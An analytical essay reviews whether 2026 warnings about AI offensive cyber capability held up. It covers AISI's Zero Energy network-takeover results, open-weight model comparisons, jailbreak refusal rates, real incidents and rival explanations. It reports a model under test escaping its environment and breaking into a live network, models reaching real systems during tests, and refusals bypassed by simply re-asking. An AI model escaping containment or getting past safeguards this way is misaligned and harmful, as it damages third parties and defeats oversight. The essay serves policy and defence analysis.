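The European Union already has stricter rules on insecure products than any of the five countries seems likely to adopt soon. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with the main obligations starting in December 2027. The EU's revised product liability rules also cover defects caused by missing security updates. Large software companies tend to sell much the same product everywhere, so British and Australian customers may benefit from the European rules before their own governments act. The British bill has been in development for more than five years, and at that pace a liability law that starts with a consultation in 2027 would arrive in about 2032.

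Holding AI developers liable for attacks carried out with their models would be harder, because a victim would have to show which model the attacker used. Google could not identify the model in the criminal case it reported in May. An attacker might also use an open-weight model from a developer in another country. Duties that apply before an attack, such as outside testing, reporting serious jailbreaks and delaying an unsafe release, do not depend on identifying the model an attacker used.

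In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked developers for something similar. According to the Cabinet Office, he told them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was also only a request. A developer that ignored it would risk bad publicity, while a hospital that fails to patch in time may have to cancel operations.

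## Did the following five months bear the warning out?

By early December 2026, the agency heads' forecast of what AI models would be able to do had largely come true. An OpenAI model with its safeguards off had taken over a simulated network that was better defended than the one Claude Mythos Preview beat in the spring. There was much less evidence of the attacks that such an ability might lead to. In November, British officials pointed to a surge in newly found flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

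### A network with no planted way in

In a post published by Britain's NCSC on 1 December, Peter Haigh responded to a new AISI test and wrote of a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. For the test, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

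AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was weakly defended, and AISI had planted the flaws that formed a route through it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model has to find its own way in.

| OpenAI model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
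| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models made guesses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its networks before.

Critics of the statement had complained that the agency heads measured their forecast against "industry expectations" that nobody had written down. One expert body, AISI, described its expectations after this test, when its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He wrote this only after the models had won, but AISI would hardly have spent five months on a test that it expected to be too easy on first use.

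The result has limits. Nobody was monitoring the network or trying to remove the intruder, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to the inside of the network than AISI had intended, though it gave them no passwords. The result may therefore not predict what would happen to an organisation that exposes very little to the internet.

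The NCSC was also careful. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), KBY Technologies' detailed account of the post, the agency warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's recommended security standards. That phrase is not on the agency's probability scale, so readers again have no number. The NCSC thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

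The post also supports the statement's milder claim, that assumptions about risk go out of date in "months, not years". The NCSC said that an organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now probably out of date, even though one from December 2025 was less than a year old. The agency also asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". It had previously recommended patching them within five days.

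### A second set of tests

GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests other than Zero Energy. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the two on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

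### Did an open-weight model catch up with Mythos Preview?

In April, Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An open-weight model with the same ability would let anyone attack a weakly defended network without a company monitoring how they used the model.

No open-weight model had that capability at the start of the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind, a narrower gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. However, AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight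 developers would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus. V4-Pro's built-in safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

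The next candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it "significantly below" the latest frontier models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

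On The Last Ones, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Moonshot then published the weights, so within a few months of Mythos Preview's announcement, anyone with suitable computers could run a model that sometimes finished a 32-step attack. Ten attempts are too few to show that one success is worse than three. Kimi K3 typically got only about halfway, roughly as far as Opus 4.6, and was much weaker at writing exploits, which is better evidence of a gap.

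Results from the autumn are harder to compare. In November the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model was only slightly behind Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI cyber model, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026). Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that is half a year behind can still score only a few points lower on a test that is fairly easy for both models.

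Moonshot removed hacking material from the data used to train its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping ordinary programming skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions.

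The filtered model failed about twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. This fits Anthropic's April explanation that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came largely from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer can remove hacking material from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking. Because Moonshot cannot control copies of the model, other people can try to train it on the material the company left out.

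On the available evidence, open-weight models had not reached Mythos Preview's April level in July but may have done so by December. The autumn tests do not settle the matter because they compared open-weight models with systems other than Mythos Preview. In its December post, the NCSC was more definite about a much higher level of ability. It expects open models to reach something comparable to the Zero Energy results during 2027.

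Attackers do not have to wait for that if they can misuse a model already on sale. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models as well as the most advanced ones. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November, although OpenAI says its hacking ability meets the company's "Critical" threshold. The public version depends on safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test.

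OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried twenty different jailbreaks would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones, and one answer would not be enough for a takeover like the one in Zero Energy, which takes hours of work.

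### Who used AI to break into real systems?

Some of the clearest break-ins after June were accidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as trying passwords or keys left exposed.

One of these accidents may have gone much further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model under test found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network.

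These incidents are a partial answer to the objection that AI models have only beaten simulations. They don't show that criminals or spies can do the same, since the people running the tests had access to strong models and were not trying to stay hidden.

| Incident | Who reported it | What AI contributed | Deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reaching real systems in tests, summer | Martin | Mostly basic break-ins, some with exposed credentials | No |
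| Hugging Face incident, July | Booz Allen | Finding new flaws and carrying out the intrusion | No |
| Government organisations in an Asian country, by mid-August | Booz Allen, citing reports | "Autonomous capabilities" | Yes, by suspected Chinese actors |
| Suspected theft from Binance, October | Lambert, citing press reports | Nothing established | Yes, if confirmed |

The August case most closely matches what the agency heads feared, but the evidence for it is poor. Booz Allen wrote only that the attackers had "reportedly" used such tools, did not name the country or the organisations, and did not explain how much the AI did by itself. The firm, a consultancy, also argues in the same document for faster American work on AI for attack and defence. Google's and Anthropic's cases from before June were better documented because each company described evidence its own staff had seen.

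People called a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and a flaw affecting GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. Then the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions. Lambert mentioned the theft in a post about AI and hacking, but pointed out that the cryptocurrency industry has a very long history of such thefts. The post appeared the day after the news broke, too soon for anyone to know much about the cause.

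The NCSC's November review described AI's help to attackers more cautiously than the June statement did. In June the six agency heads stated as fact that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says only that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. It adds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. A hospital, for example, would still face criminals who want a ransom, but perhaps more of them, working faster.

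### Did serious incidents become more common?

The number of "nationally significant" cyber incidents in Britain more than doubled well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The NCSC counted 204 in the year to August 2025, or about four a week, up from 89 a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). In April 2026, Richard Horne said that the agency was still handling about four a week, as Daily Maverick (2026) reported.

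No model as strong as Mythos Preview caused the jump from 89 to 204, and whatever did cause it could push the number up again. A later increase would therefore not be enough to show that such models were responsible. Horne also said that the most damaging attacks increasingly involved governments rather than criminal gangs alone, so a political crisis could raise the count without any change in AI.

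Figures for incidents affecting critical infrastructure are also a poor baseline. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC handled 200 such incidents between January and May 2026, but RUSI, which hosted the lecture where Horne gave the figure, described it as covering the year to May. That is about 40 incidents a month by Computer Weekly's account and 17 by RUSI's. Anyone comparing a later figure with the wrong rate could misjudge whether incidents had surged.

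The agencies' 2026 annual reports cannot settle the question either, because their reporting years end too early. If the NCSC kept to the same twelve months as in 2025, its new count stops at the end of August and includes only ten weeks after the statement. At four incidents a week, ten weeks would normally bring about 40, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 28 to 52. A real increase of a quarter, to about 50, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

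The overlap is even smaller for the other three countries. The Australian and New Zealand agencies usually count by a year that ends on 30 June, eight days after the statement. Canada's agency usually reports on a year that ends in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The three agencies' totals for 2025–26 can show how bad things were when the heads signed the statement, but not whether the forecast was right. The first annual counts that cover a full year after the warning will come out in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

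On 3 November Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, which suggests that the rise had not yet happened.

### Many more fixes, but no matching rise in exploitation

At the launch of the NCSC's annual review, Horne said that major technology companies were "now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update" and that the volunteers and companies that maintain the core of Linux had patched more than a thousand in October alone. Horne also said AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever."

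Martin reported that British officials treated these numbers as evidence that the transformation predicted in June was under way, and warned that it was speeding up. But experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The situation was similar in September, when software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

The fixes are real progress, but Linux's maintainers give a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, so a thousand patched vulnerabilities does not mean a thousand ways for a stranger to take over a server. The flaws were in the software before October, some of them for years, and an attacker who knew about one could have used it in secret.

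A patch also protects only the people who install it. A record month of patches gives attackers a public list of flaws that a factory updating twice a year may not fix for months. The gap between fixes and attacks could therefore close quickly even if no one finds another flaw.

The finding rules out a large, noisy wave of attacks by early November, but not a quiet increase in spying. Victims may not discover a careful intruder for months, and some never report the break-in.

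### Why had attacks not risen?

The simplest explanation is that attackers needed more time. For most of the period, the strongest models were restricted or protected by safeguards, and open-weight models were months behind. Criminals whose existing methods still made money had little reason to change them. If this is right, exploitation should rise in 2027, soon after open-weight models become good enough, and organisations that patch slowly should be hit first.

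Another possibility is that defenders gained first. Software makers can search their own code with restricted models before attackers have anything as good, and the record number of fixes suggests that many did. If so, the number of serious flaws found in well-maintained software should peak and then fall as the old ones run out. Total exploitation would stay roughly flat in 2027, with more of the damage falling on old systems that nobody patches. Lambert expects the rise in flaws found to level off, but only after a long time.

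In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a strong reason to doubt that defenders will stay ahead. He argued that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where an automated patch can cause some of the same disruption as an attack, such as cutting off staff's remote access. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

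The argument is convincing when applied to people who run a hospital's network, but less so for those who write its software. A programmer searching for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker and can test a fix on a copy before any customer sees it. This may be why the gains by November showed up so clearly in software makers' patches. By Chismon's argument, the second half of the job should be slower, since customers have to install all those patches without breaking anything.

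As a starting point, Chismon suggested that defenders judge each automated action by how far it reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether they can undo it. Summarising threat reports for an analyst is safe on all five counts, but shutting off a hospital's network is not.

It is also possible that attackers were already using AI widely and nobody recognised it, since investigators usually find the exploit but not the conversation in which a model wrote it. This could explain why so few attacks are attributed to AI, but not why the total number of attacks stayed flat, because the total includes break-ins whether a person or a model wrote the code.

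Attackers could have made hidden use of AI without the total number of recorded attacks rising, in two cases. Gangs might have used AI to carry out the same number of break-ins with fewer people. Or AI might have led to more break-ins that victims have not yet noticed. In the second case, investigators in 2027 should keep finding intrusions that began in the second half of 2026, and estimates for that period should rise.

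Finally, the heads may have overstated how much harm the models' abilities would lead to. Attackers already had more known, unpatched flaws than they could use, so a model that supplies more may change little. VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited just two of 442 flaws linked to Anthropic's work fits that view. After Zero Energy, it is hard to argue that the heads overstated the abilities themselves, and Epoch AI had already found good evidence of a jump in exploit writing before the statement.

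The main reason to doubt the sceptic is that models could make attacks cheaper. When a break-in takes a skilled person days, criminals choose victims worth the effort. If a model can do the work for a few hundred dollars, small firms that criminals previously ignored may become worth attacking. In November, attackers could not simply buy the Zero Energy result at that price, because the public model had its safeguards on. If open-weight models become as capable, this protection will disappear.

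| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need more time | Exploitation rises once strong open-weight models are available, first at organisations that patch slowly | No rise long after attackers can download such models |
| Defenders gained first | New serious flaws peak and fall in well-maintained software, and total exploitation stays roughly flat | A rise in break-ins at organisations that patch promptly |
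| Attacks went unrecognised | Investigators keep discovering intrusions from 2026, or find gangs doing the same work with fewer people | Careful searches of old records that find little |
| The danger was overstated | British incidents stay near four a week even after open-weight models improve | A sustained rise with evidence that AI caused it |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and a combination of delay and early gains for defenders fits the evidence best. Software makers had the strong models first and visibly used them, while most attackers did not yet have unrestricted access to anything comparable. But the delay explanation needs a deadline, because anyone defending it can always say that attackers need a little longer. The NCSC expects open models to reach the Zero Energy level during 2027. If they do, and serious incidents still number about four a week a year later,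 delay will no longer be a good explanation.
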